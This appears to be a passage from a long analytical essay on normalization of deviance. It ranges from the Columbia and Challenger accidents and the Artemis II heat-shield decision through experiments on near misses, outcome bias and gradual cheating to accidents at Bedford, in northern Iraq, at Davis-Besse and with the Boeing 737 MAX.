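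Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's stronger bottom layer. Nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large. The engineers used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, for the carbon panels. It indicated that a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers. The engineers were right to want pictures, but they too had explained away alarming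 results.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told a meeting on 21 January that damage was not really a factor during the flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. The board later worked out a rescue and repair scenario that might have brought the crew home. Ham mainly wanted to know whether the argument for flying after STS-112 had been sound, because the next launch depended on it. She looked it up that morning and wrote to Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". They had both attended the October review without challenging it. If the argument was bad, it also gave no reason to think Columbia was safe, but their exchange was about future flights.

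NASA had handled a similar problem differently in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. When analysts saw debris hit Atlantis, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The orbiter landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. There was a thick aluminium plate under the missing tile, and the mission's commander later said that heat might otherwise have burned through. The flight was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk or pictures from outside.

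### How far the comparison with Challenger holds

The board concluded that inadequate concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned to NASA by 2003. Its chapter *History As Cause* (2003) compared Columbia with Challenger and described both as cases of normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is weaker support for her theory than it appears. The e-mails, review slides and anomaly records are better evidence. They show people using past survival as evidence of safety, much as NASA had done with the O-rings.

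Foam fits the theory less neatly in other respects. O-ring damage was rare at first, and NASA raised the amount it would accept in identifiable steps. The tank shed roughly the same amount of debris from the first flight onward, and NASA mainly changed how it classified that debris. The board also found that NASA had not followed its own rules on foam, whereas Vaughan had found that it followed its rules in the Challenger case. The mission management team, for example, was supposed to meet every day but met only five times during Columbia's flight. Thiokol's engineers had only hours to argue against launching Challenger, while Columbia's engineers had days to get the information they were asking for.

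NASA had made real changes after 1986. It redesigned the booster joint, stopped flying for 32 months and moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters. The Rogers Commission had also recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority, and each space centre kept a safety staff that reported to the centre's own director. (The board went on to propose an independent technical authority.)

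The conditions around these reforms then got worse. The shuttle budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. It stopped calling the shuttle "operational" in the way an airliner is, but still planned as if it could launch on or near any chosen date. The space station made that schedule harder to keep, because its parts had to go up in a fixed order and one late flight delayed the rest. How much each of these changes contributed is unknown. Safety also didn't simply fall back to its old level. NASA lost one of the 88 flights after Challenger, compared with one of the first 25, though two accidents are too few to measure a trend.

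The first shuttle flight after Columbia also shed a large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank. NASA paused flights again and redesigned the tank before the next launch, as BTW Media recounts.

### The Artemis heat shield

Critics used Vaughan's term again before Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972. Its capsule, Orion, has a heat shield made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, chunks broke off in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general concluded in 2024 that a crew would probably have been all right, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. By then NASA could not replace the shield for Artemis II without a long delay or more money.

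After two years of investigation, NASA announced in December 2024 that the Avcoat had not been porous enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that investigators studied pieces of the recovered shield, heated samples in ground facilities, and found that the more porous parts of the shield had not lost material in the same way. NASA decided to keep the existing shield but bring the capsule in more steeply, so it would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. This cut the distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, leaving less room to avoid bad weather. NASA did not test the new path on an uncrewed flight.

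The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* argued that NASA should have fixed Orion's heat shield instead of accepting a departure from its standard, and that the new shield was worse than the old one in the respect under suspicion. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reported that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a half-day review with outside experts in January 2026 and declared "full confidence" in the shield. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, attended and was not persuaded. Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* quotes him as seeing "the exact behaviors" that had led to the shuttle accidents. Another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, took part in NASA's investigation and considered the risk acceptable.

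The four Artemis II astronauts landed safely on 10 April 2026 (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026). NASA published its detailed analysis of the heat shield in October and counted nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, 2026).

The safe landing alone is weak evidence about whether the critics were right. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who opposed the plan, had told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed and put the risk of shield failure between one in five and one in 50. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely beforehand should still give the one-in-five figure a 45 per cent chance after one success.

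The fall from 103 damaged places to nine is much better evidence, because it came after NASA had said what caused the damage and changed the flight path accordingly. NASA also found the shield's performance consistent with its ground tests. These results support NASA's explanation, although one flight cannot establish how reliable the shield was. They also don't settle whether NASA should have put people on board. An uncrewed flight could have produced the same evidence without risking four lives, but it would have cost more and caused a longer delay.

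As in the shuttle cases, NASA flew people on Artemis II with a known flaw when fixing it would have disrupted the schedule. But NASA had spent years looking for the cause, changed the flight plan and defended its decision in public. It also doesn't appear to be accepting nine damaged places as the new standard. For Artemis III it is switching to more porous Avcoat, which should prevent the losses altogether, according to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026). That mission will stay in Earth orbit, so the new material will face a gentler re-entry on its first flight.

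## Why does each step look safe to the people taking it?

Suppose a review board may accept a condition up to 10 per cent worse than the last one it accepted. Starting from the original limit, after ten reviews it can have accepted a condition 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times that limit. If the board measured the 10 per cent from the original limit each time, it could approve the first step but would have to refuse the second, which would take the condition 21 per cent past the limit.

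The calculation gives the most that a board with a moving baseline could accept under this rule. It doesn't predict what an organization will do. Erosion in NASA's field joints, for example, rose and fell instead of climbing steadily.

A moving baseline is more dangerous because bad results don't reliably warn people in time. People often get a long run of good results before a bad one.

### What 24 safe flights can show

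The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. If every flight carried the same chance of disaster, *p*, and no flight affected the next, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 12 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only failure rates above about 12 per cent per flight. A rate of 3 per cent would produce 24 straight successes almost half the time.

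Dividing three by the number of flights without a loss gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 flights without a loss. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, a figure that flight experience alone could support only after about 300,000 such flights. The calculation also assumes that every flight carries equal risk, which is generous because none of the 24 earlier flights had launched with joints anywhere near as cold as those on Challenger's last flight.

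Each step looks safe partly because, on its own, it probably is safe. Even if 12 per cent of launches failed, someone who predicted a safe flight every time would be right about 88 per cent of them.

A count of safe flights also leaves out how close any of them came to disaster. An engineer might be 90 per cent sure that a design is sound. If it is sound, each flight has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster and a one in 100 chance of a near miss. If it is flawed, those chances are one in 20 and one in four. The engineer would then put the overall risk of disaster at about 0.6 per cent per flight.

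Now suppose a flight ends in a near miss. Near misses are 25 times as likely if the design is flawed, so the engineer should become about 74 per cent sure that it is. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence. The estimated risk for the next flight rises to 3.7 per cent, about six times what it was. If the engineer records the same flight only as "no disaster", the estimate falls slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57 per cent.

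These figures are invented, but a near miss should raise the estimate whenever near misses are more common in dangerous systems than in safe ones, which they usually are. There are exceptions. If engineers doubted that a backup valve would hold, and it then held at full pressure, they have reason to trust the backup valve more, though they have also learned that the main valve can fail.

### Near misses that count as successes

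Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people find near-misses reassuring. Their participants, who included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, read about a manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Short of time, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and lower after the loss.

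In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about the rover's earlier near misses. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others, according to *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article by the two researchers and Peter Madsen.

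Some extra confidence might have been reasonable, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its failure data suggest. But both groups estimated the risk at 40 per cent. The near-miss group seemed to have become more comfortable with the risk without lowering its estimate. If this happens in a real review, asking people to estimate the risk will not reveal that they have become more comfortable with it.

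How someone describes a near miss also affects what others do about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when they saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The evidence about danger could be much the same in both cases.

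The findings on this point agree with one another, and the inclusion of NASA staff in the first experiment strengthens them. But they come largely from one group of researchers and rely heavily on imaginary decisions, and someone who would drive an imaginary rover into a storm might hesitate with a real one. *Interpreting near misses*, by the workplace-safety association AIHA, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal".

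### Judging a decision by its result

The ratings of the lucky manager are an example of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) reports five studies of this bias with undergraduates. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but which kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated the decision more highly when they read that the man had lived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said that they should not.

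This finding has held up well. In 2023 Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of the five studies with 692 people online, following a plan they had published in advance, and found the bias again. It is less clear how far the bias extends to moral judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failed attempt, also planned in advance, to repeat a study in which people had rated a decision as less ethical when chance made it turn out badly.

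A board reviewing a launch that went well could still conclude that approving it had been a mistake. Outcome bias seems to make this correction hard, so a bad approval that happened to turn out well can become a precedent.

### Gradual and sudden change

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports what looks like a direct test of a moving baseline. Participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. Each approval earned them 4 per cent of the estimate. One time in ten, a computer checked the answer and fined them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10 per cent.

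In the first study, 76 participants saw estimates of the money in a jar that always held about $10. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same six inflated estimates. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, and people who had seen the jump approved 24 per cent, a large difference by the standards of psychology. The rising estimates had already broken the 10 per cent rule by the fourth round, when they reached $11.21 against the true amount. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so greed is not an obvious explanation.

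The second study, with 74 people, tested whether participants had come to believe the inflated figures. After two rounds at $14, they estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 for the other group. If that result is right, the slow rise changed what people thought was in the jar as well as what they would sign. This would make the experiment unusually relevant to NASA, where engineers believed their own revised judgments.

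The penny-jar paper is no longer reliable evidence. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson began setting out evidence of fraud in four other papers that Francesca Gino had co-authored. Gino has denied falsifying data. In 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

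It has problems of its own, however. Gino's collaborators set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record who had handled the data in their joint work. Its entry for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies and records that Max Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. A smaller problem is that one significance test in the second study seems to treat percentages as numbers of people, which exaggerates the strength of the result but does not reverse it.

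People may still find gradual change easier to accept. The idea is plausible, and one failed replication cannot disprove it, but arguing for it requires other evidence.

### Does a small lapse lead to a larger one?

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) examined people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of cheating by others. In one experiment, participants solved problems for money over three rounds. When the pay rose in stages from 25 cents a problem to $2.50, half of them cheated in the first round and 60 per cent in the last, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by Big Think. In a group that could not cheat until the last round, about 30 per cent did. But the first group had already had two chances to cheat, so the comparison can't separate the effect of gradual change from that of practice.

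In another of their experiments, 92 participants spent 50 rounds judging which side of a line had more dots. They could sometimes earn more by giving the wrong answer. One group got gradually more of these temptations, while the other got none until the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the results and found that 26.1 per cent of the gradual group (about 12 people) cheated at every opportunity at the end, compared with 6.5 per cent of the other group (about 3 people). The criterion was also stricter for the second group, because its members counted only if they cheated the first time they could.

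Shortly before the end, Welsh's group asked participants how much they agreed with excuses such as that it was fine to choose the wrong side as long as you tried. People in the gradual group accepted more of these excuses, which seemed to explain part of their extra cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that in one experiment the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand.

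In *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether dishonesty grows even when the temptation doesn't. Participants advised a partner on how much money was in a jar, and in some rounds they earned more if the partner guessed too high. When lying paid, the lies grew during the session. The study had 80 volunteers, according to PsyPost, and the researchers scanned the brains of 25 of them. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as the lying went on, and larger drops predicted bigger lies later. The team suggests that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American in *Liar, Liar* that the brain result needed to be repeated with more people.

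Other researchers have looked for escalation and not found it. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had people roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers supposedly earning more. Honest reports would average about 3.5. In an experiment with 40 people, the average was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so lying if anything declined. In a second experiment, with 46 people, lying did not change reliably over time. Participants also had to memorize strings of letters, and they could not choose the size of a lie as freely as Garrett's participants could, so these results don't refute the earlier ones, but they suggest that escalation depends on the situation. It may also depend on the person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* describes the evidence as mixed, because some people respond to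 a lapse by behaving better.

Dan Ariely, who co-wrote both Garrett's paper and the 2025 reanalysis, also co-wrote a 2012 paper with Gino and Bazerman claiming that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021 after researchers found evidence of fabricated data. Ariely has denied fabricating data. FORRT's replication database entry, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, also records a failed replication of the paper. The retraction does not concern Garrett's results or Welsh's, but it is a good reason to want independent replications of both.

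Even if these findings hold, they may describe something different from what happened at NASA. In one of their experiments, Reeck and Ariely asked 79 people afterwards to rate their own behaviour. Of these, 22 had ended up cheating constantly, and they rated their behaviour as less accurate and less ethical than the others rated theirs. They also disapproved of constant cheating in general as much as everyone else did. They had broken a standard they still held, whereas the engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had changed theirs. The cheaters are probably more like nurses who share passwords to get round a rule.

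In the same experiment, half of the participants saw a running total of their earnings after each answer, and 45 per cent of them slid into constant cheating. The other half saw how many times they had answered "left" and "right", and only 10 per cent of them did so. The counts made it easier to notice a lopsided pattern that no single answer would reveal.

### When people become stricter

A moving baseline can also make people less tolerant. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither telling them about the change in advance nor offering them money to stay consistent stopped this.

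The researchers found the same pattern in more serious judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see threats in faces they had previously considered harmless. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected proposals they would earlier have allowed. By analogy, a safety team that has dealt with its worst problems may start treating minor ones as serious without noticing that its standard has become stricter.

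This counts against the idea that people simply get used to danger, but the researchers also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. Both results make sense if people judge each case partly by comparison with recent ones. Their idea of a threat would then expand when threats become rare and shrink when threats become common. O-ring damage was becoming more common in 1984 and 1985, so on this account Thiokol and Marshall should have become harder to alarm. However, judging coloured dots is very different from judging damaged seals, and the engineers could also read in written analyses that the damage was acceptable.

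### From one person to an organization

The experimenters chose the size and direction of every step, so their results don't show why an organization would keep moving in the same direction. A board that compares each condition with the last one could tighten its standard as easily as loosen it, and without steady pressure in one direction, its decisions might just wander. Production pressure, which is central to both Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts, could keep them moving one way. Paying participants a few cents per answer in a session of perhaps an hour does little to reproduce the pressure of a launch schedule or a threatened contract.

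Most of the participants also worked alone and saw every step themselves. In an organization, the person who approves the fifth exception may have joined after the fourth, and may know about the earlier ones only from a summary. That person can treat the last accepted condition as normal without being biased, because nobody has shown them anything else. Experiments on individuals could therefore underestimate how easily a group drifts.

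They could also overestimate it. Organizations can write down the original limit, record every exception and bring in reviewers who have no stake in the answer, none of which a person looking at a penny jar can do. Involving more people helps if they make different mistakes and can correct one another, but it helps much less if they share a bias or all rely on one team's analysis.

Finally, the experimenters knew how much money was in the jar, so they could tell that a person who approved $14 was wrong. Engineers who relax a limit may have learned that it was too strict, and their colleagues may not be able to tell for years whether they were right. Finding out how often relaxed limits lead to accidents requires records from real organizations, including those that relaxed a limit and never had one.

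## How well does the pattern hold in other industries?

Researchers have used Vaughan's idea to explain accidents and risky habits on oil rigs and railways, in hospital wards and among fire crews. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed this work in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four academic databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and similar terms, and got 147 results. They excluded papers that were off topic, unavailable to them in full or only about the space shuttle. Of the 33 papers left, 14 were about healthcare.

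The team sorted these papers' findings into seven factors. Production pressure, leadership, workplace culture and badly designed procedures encourage people to take shortcuts. When nothing bad happens, people lose their sense of danger, which the team calls risk normalization. If the organization also responds weakly to early warnings, the shortcut becomes routine and the cycle continues. For example, some clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken because the next operation is waiting. Some train drivers pass so many warning signals on an ordinary journey that they come to discount them.

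The evidence behind the seven factors is weak. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data, and many of the others were case studies. One researcher did all the coding. Sedlar and colleagues did not assess the papers' quality because they thought the usual tools don't suit conceptual work. Instead, they accepted a paper's inclusion in the databases as enough. They acknowledge most of these limitations and call their model preliminary and untested.

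The review searched for papers that use the term "normalization of deviance," and such a search will mostly find authors who already think the term fits. The review can therefore show how people write about the pattern, but not how often it happens. Risk normalization, for example, came up in eight of the nine papers on energy and process plants but only three of the 14 on healthcare. Nurses may be more alert to danger than refinery workers, or healthcare researchers may use other words for risk normalization.

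Accident investigations are a better test, because they can compare a written rule with records of what people did.

### The control check at Bedford

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. Gulfstream's procedures required them to move the controls through their full range before every takeoff, a check that would have revealed the problem in seconds.

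The jet's data recorder showed that its pilots had failed to complete the check before 98 per cent of the previous 175 flights, according to AIN's *NTSB Faults Pilot Compliance, Gust Lock in GIV Crash* (2015). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, listed the crew's "habitual noncompliance with checklists" as a contributing cause. It also blamed Gulfstream for a mechanism that should have prevented a takeoff with the lock on but didn't. It blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for missing this when it certified the aircraft.

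This is excellent evidence of a habit, but weaker evidence of how it formed. The pilots were already skipping nearly every check in the recorded flights, so the 98 per cent figure can't show whether the habit developed gradually. They also couldn't have learned much about the danger from their own experience, because about 170 flights without an accident rule out only a risk above roughly 1.8 per cent per flight.

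The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, to find out how common the problem was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used data that operators already collected to monitor their flights. Pilots did only part of the check, or none of it, on nearly 18 per cent of 144,000 flights, according to Flying's *NBAA Reports on Bizav Flight Crew Non-Compliance*. They skipped it entirely on about 2 per cent of all flights, so the Bedford crew was an extreme case of a common failing. The true industry-wide rate may well be higher, since operators who monitor their flights are probably more careful than average.

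The survey also gives a rough idea of how dangerous the habit was. It covered about 25,000 flights without a full check. If one in 1,000 had ended in a crash, there would have been 25 crashes, and business aviation had far fewer. Pilots who skipped the check were almost always right that the flight would be fine. But the check takes so little time that even a tiny risk is a good reason to do it.

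### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. All four aircraft were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The operation's aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, describes the rules for flights in the zone. Fighters had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Fighter pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to an officer aboard an AWACS, a flying radar and control station. That officer could stop an attack.

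Leveson, Allen and Storey show in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* how practice had changed before the accident. The helicopters flew so often to a town just inside the zone that the Army had an official exception to the rule that fighters enter first, but nobody told the fighter pilots. AWACS controllers were supposed to hand each aircraft to a different controller when it entered the zone. They usually didn't do this for helicopters, probably because the trips were short and repeated handoffs seemed inefficient.

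That day the helicopters flew deep into the zone and had been there about an hour when the F-15s arrived. The fighter pilots believed no friendly helicopters were in the area. They got no consistent reply from the electronic identification system. Each made one fast pass, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi aircraft.

Nearly two years of inquiries had found no single culprit, and Snook, who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, wanted to explain how this could happen. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarises the four stages in his theory of practical drift. Planners write rules for when units depend closely on one another. At first, people follow them even when the day's work doesn't require it. They then adapt the rules to their own tasks, which works as long as the units have little to do with each other. This becomes dangerous when the units suddenly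 depend on each other again, because each still expects the others to follow the original rules.

This adds to Vaughan's account because the danger came from the combination of the helicopters' exception and the fighter pilots' belief that the zone was empty. The exception would have been reasonable if the pilots had known about it, and their belief would have been reasonable if there had been no exception. A reviewer who examined either unit alone might therefore have found little wrong.

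The commander of the operation missed it too. He flew with an F-16 squadron that received the helicopters' schedules, and he assumed that every squadron did, but the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this was drift. The Air Force's accident board traced the shootdown to a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top of the command. The board's senior legal adviser told the GAO that standards had slipped so far that reporting to the officer on the AWACS "may not have been common practice". But about a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had told their representative that the officer had final authority. It is hard to say that the organization had forgotten a rule that a senior officer had restated a week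 earlier. Other officials blamed poor discipline among the F-15 pilots.

Leveson and colleagues also reject part of Snook's explanation. Snook thought a broken computer terminal had kept two AWACS controllers from talking to each other, but controllers normally didn't hand off helicopters even when they sat side by side. Nobody measured how often crews broke the various rules, so the evidence is much less precise than in the Bedford case. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown, but there is no comparable count for a day when nothing went wrong.

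### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

The energy industry has been studied less, according to the University of Aberdeen, where Sedlar worked on the review. One of its best-documented cases did not end in disaster. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

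The plant's licence prohibited any leakage through the metal walls of the cooling system but allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Unidentified leakage rose to about 0.2 gallons a minute, well within that limit, so it looked acceptable even though the leak was breaking the stricter rule.

Other signs were more obvious. Staff left some of the boric acid deposits on the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and blamed them on leaking joints above the lid, a familiar and less serious problem. They cleaned boric acid off the plant's air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. They used to change the filters in the radiation monitors about once a month, but by late 2001 they were changing them every day or two. Like the tile repairs at NASA, the cleaning and filter changes dealt with the effects of the problem but not its cause.

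The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's task force concluded in 2002 that the plant's owner, the industry and the commission had all failed to learn from similar problems elsewhere. The commission had asked for inspections by the end of 2001 and drafted an order to shut the plant, but let it run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

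Normalization of deviance explains the years of changing filters well, but it is a poor explanation for what the plant's operator told the commission in autumn 2001 about its earlier inspections. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission. People may come to believe that a problem is harmless and later lie about how well they have checked.

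### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. The software could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when triggered by measurements of both the wing's angle to the air and the aircraft's acceleration. In 2016, after tests revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the acceleration condition. A single bad angle sensor could now trigger a movement four times as large. Under aviation rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. One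 of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the larger limit, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing to check its own work, much as AI developers judge their own models. The FAA kept most of the certification plans at first, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing.

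A congressional investigation of Boeing's 737 MAX blamed five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment", conflicts of interest among the people representing the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its regulator (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Production pressure fits Vaughan's theory well, but deliberate concealment doesn't.

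The growth of MCAS is also a poor example of gradual change. Boeing did most of the expansion in one round of redesign, and the aircraft had been in service for only about 17 months before the first crash, which left little time for anyone to get used to warnings. After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which looks more like a calculated risk than a failure to see the danger.

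A better candidate for drift is the way regulators approve new versions of old aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737 and that the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate. Such a review concentrates on what has changed since the last version, which resembles a moving baseline. But most derivatives approved this way have flown safely, including earlier 737s, so the method can't fully explain what went wrong with the MAX.

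### The organizations nobody investigated

Three of these four cases became famous because people died, and the fourth because people nearly did, so we can't work out from them how often drift ends badly.

Suppose ten of 1,000 factories have a disaster, and investigators find that nine of the ten had drifted from their safety rules. They can't tell from this alone whether drift is a warning sign, because that depends on how many of the other 990 had drifted too. If 91 had, then nine of the 100 drifting factories had a disaster, compared with one of the 900 that kept to their rules, and drift would be a very strong warning sign. If 891 had, the disaster rate would be 1 per cent in both groups, and knowing that a factory had drifted would not help an inspector predict a disaster.

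Hindsight makes this worse. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, calls it a seemingly universal truth that people identify early warning signals after a major accident. This may be because accidents really do have warning signs, but it may also be because every large organization has ignored complaints and overdue repairs, and investigators look through them only at the ones unlucky enough to have an accident.

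Studies of ordinary work suggest that people often depart from the rules. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* operations quotes a pilot who said you have to "turn a blind eye to some of it" to run a productive business. Other pilots described getting used to bad weather after days of flying through it safely. According to one of the papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, shortcuts in process plants rarely cause serious safety problems and often help the plant meet its targets.

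Some departures also make work safer. Dekker (2003) points out in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that people can cause harm by following a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, as well as by adapting it badly. Given this and the survey of control checks, probably only a small share of individual departures end in disaster. Nobody has a comparable figure for organizations that drift over many years.

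### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Regulators have sometimes relaxed a safety limit repeatedly without bad results. In 1953 the United States required two-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. This kept them off most direct routes across oceans. Jet engines then proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, and from 1985 the FAA allowed longer distances in stages. For each stage, it set a limit on how often an engine type could shut down in flight, counted across all the airlines using it.

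| Maximum time from an airport | US rule | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience normally required of the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | about 0.05 | a year with the same aircraft and engines |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | about 0.02 | a year of flights under the 120-minute limit |
| more than 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | existing approval for 180 minutes |

Airlines also had to meet stricter maintenance rules, and systems such as cargo fire suppression had to last for the whole diversion.

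When the FAA let aircraft fly up to 180 minutes from an airport instead of 120, the largest risk of a double engine failure that it would accept fell by about three-quarters. Suppose each engine shuts down *r* times per hour, the flight lasts *T* hours, and the nearest airport is *t* hours away. The chance that one of the two engines fails during the flight is about 2*rT*, and the chance that the other then fails before landing is about *rt*, so the chance of both is about 2*r*²*Tt*. For a ten-hour flight, the 120-minute standard allows a risk of about one in 10 million, and the 180-minute standard about one in 40 million.

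The FAA could check this because it counted engine shutdowns, nearly all of which end in a safe landing, instead of waiting for crashes. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a million engine-hours should produce about 20 shutdowns, which is enough to tell if the true rate is much higher.

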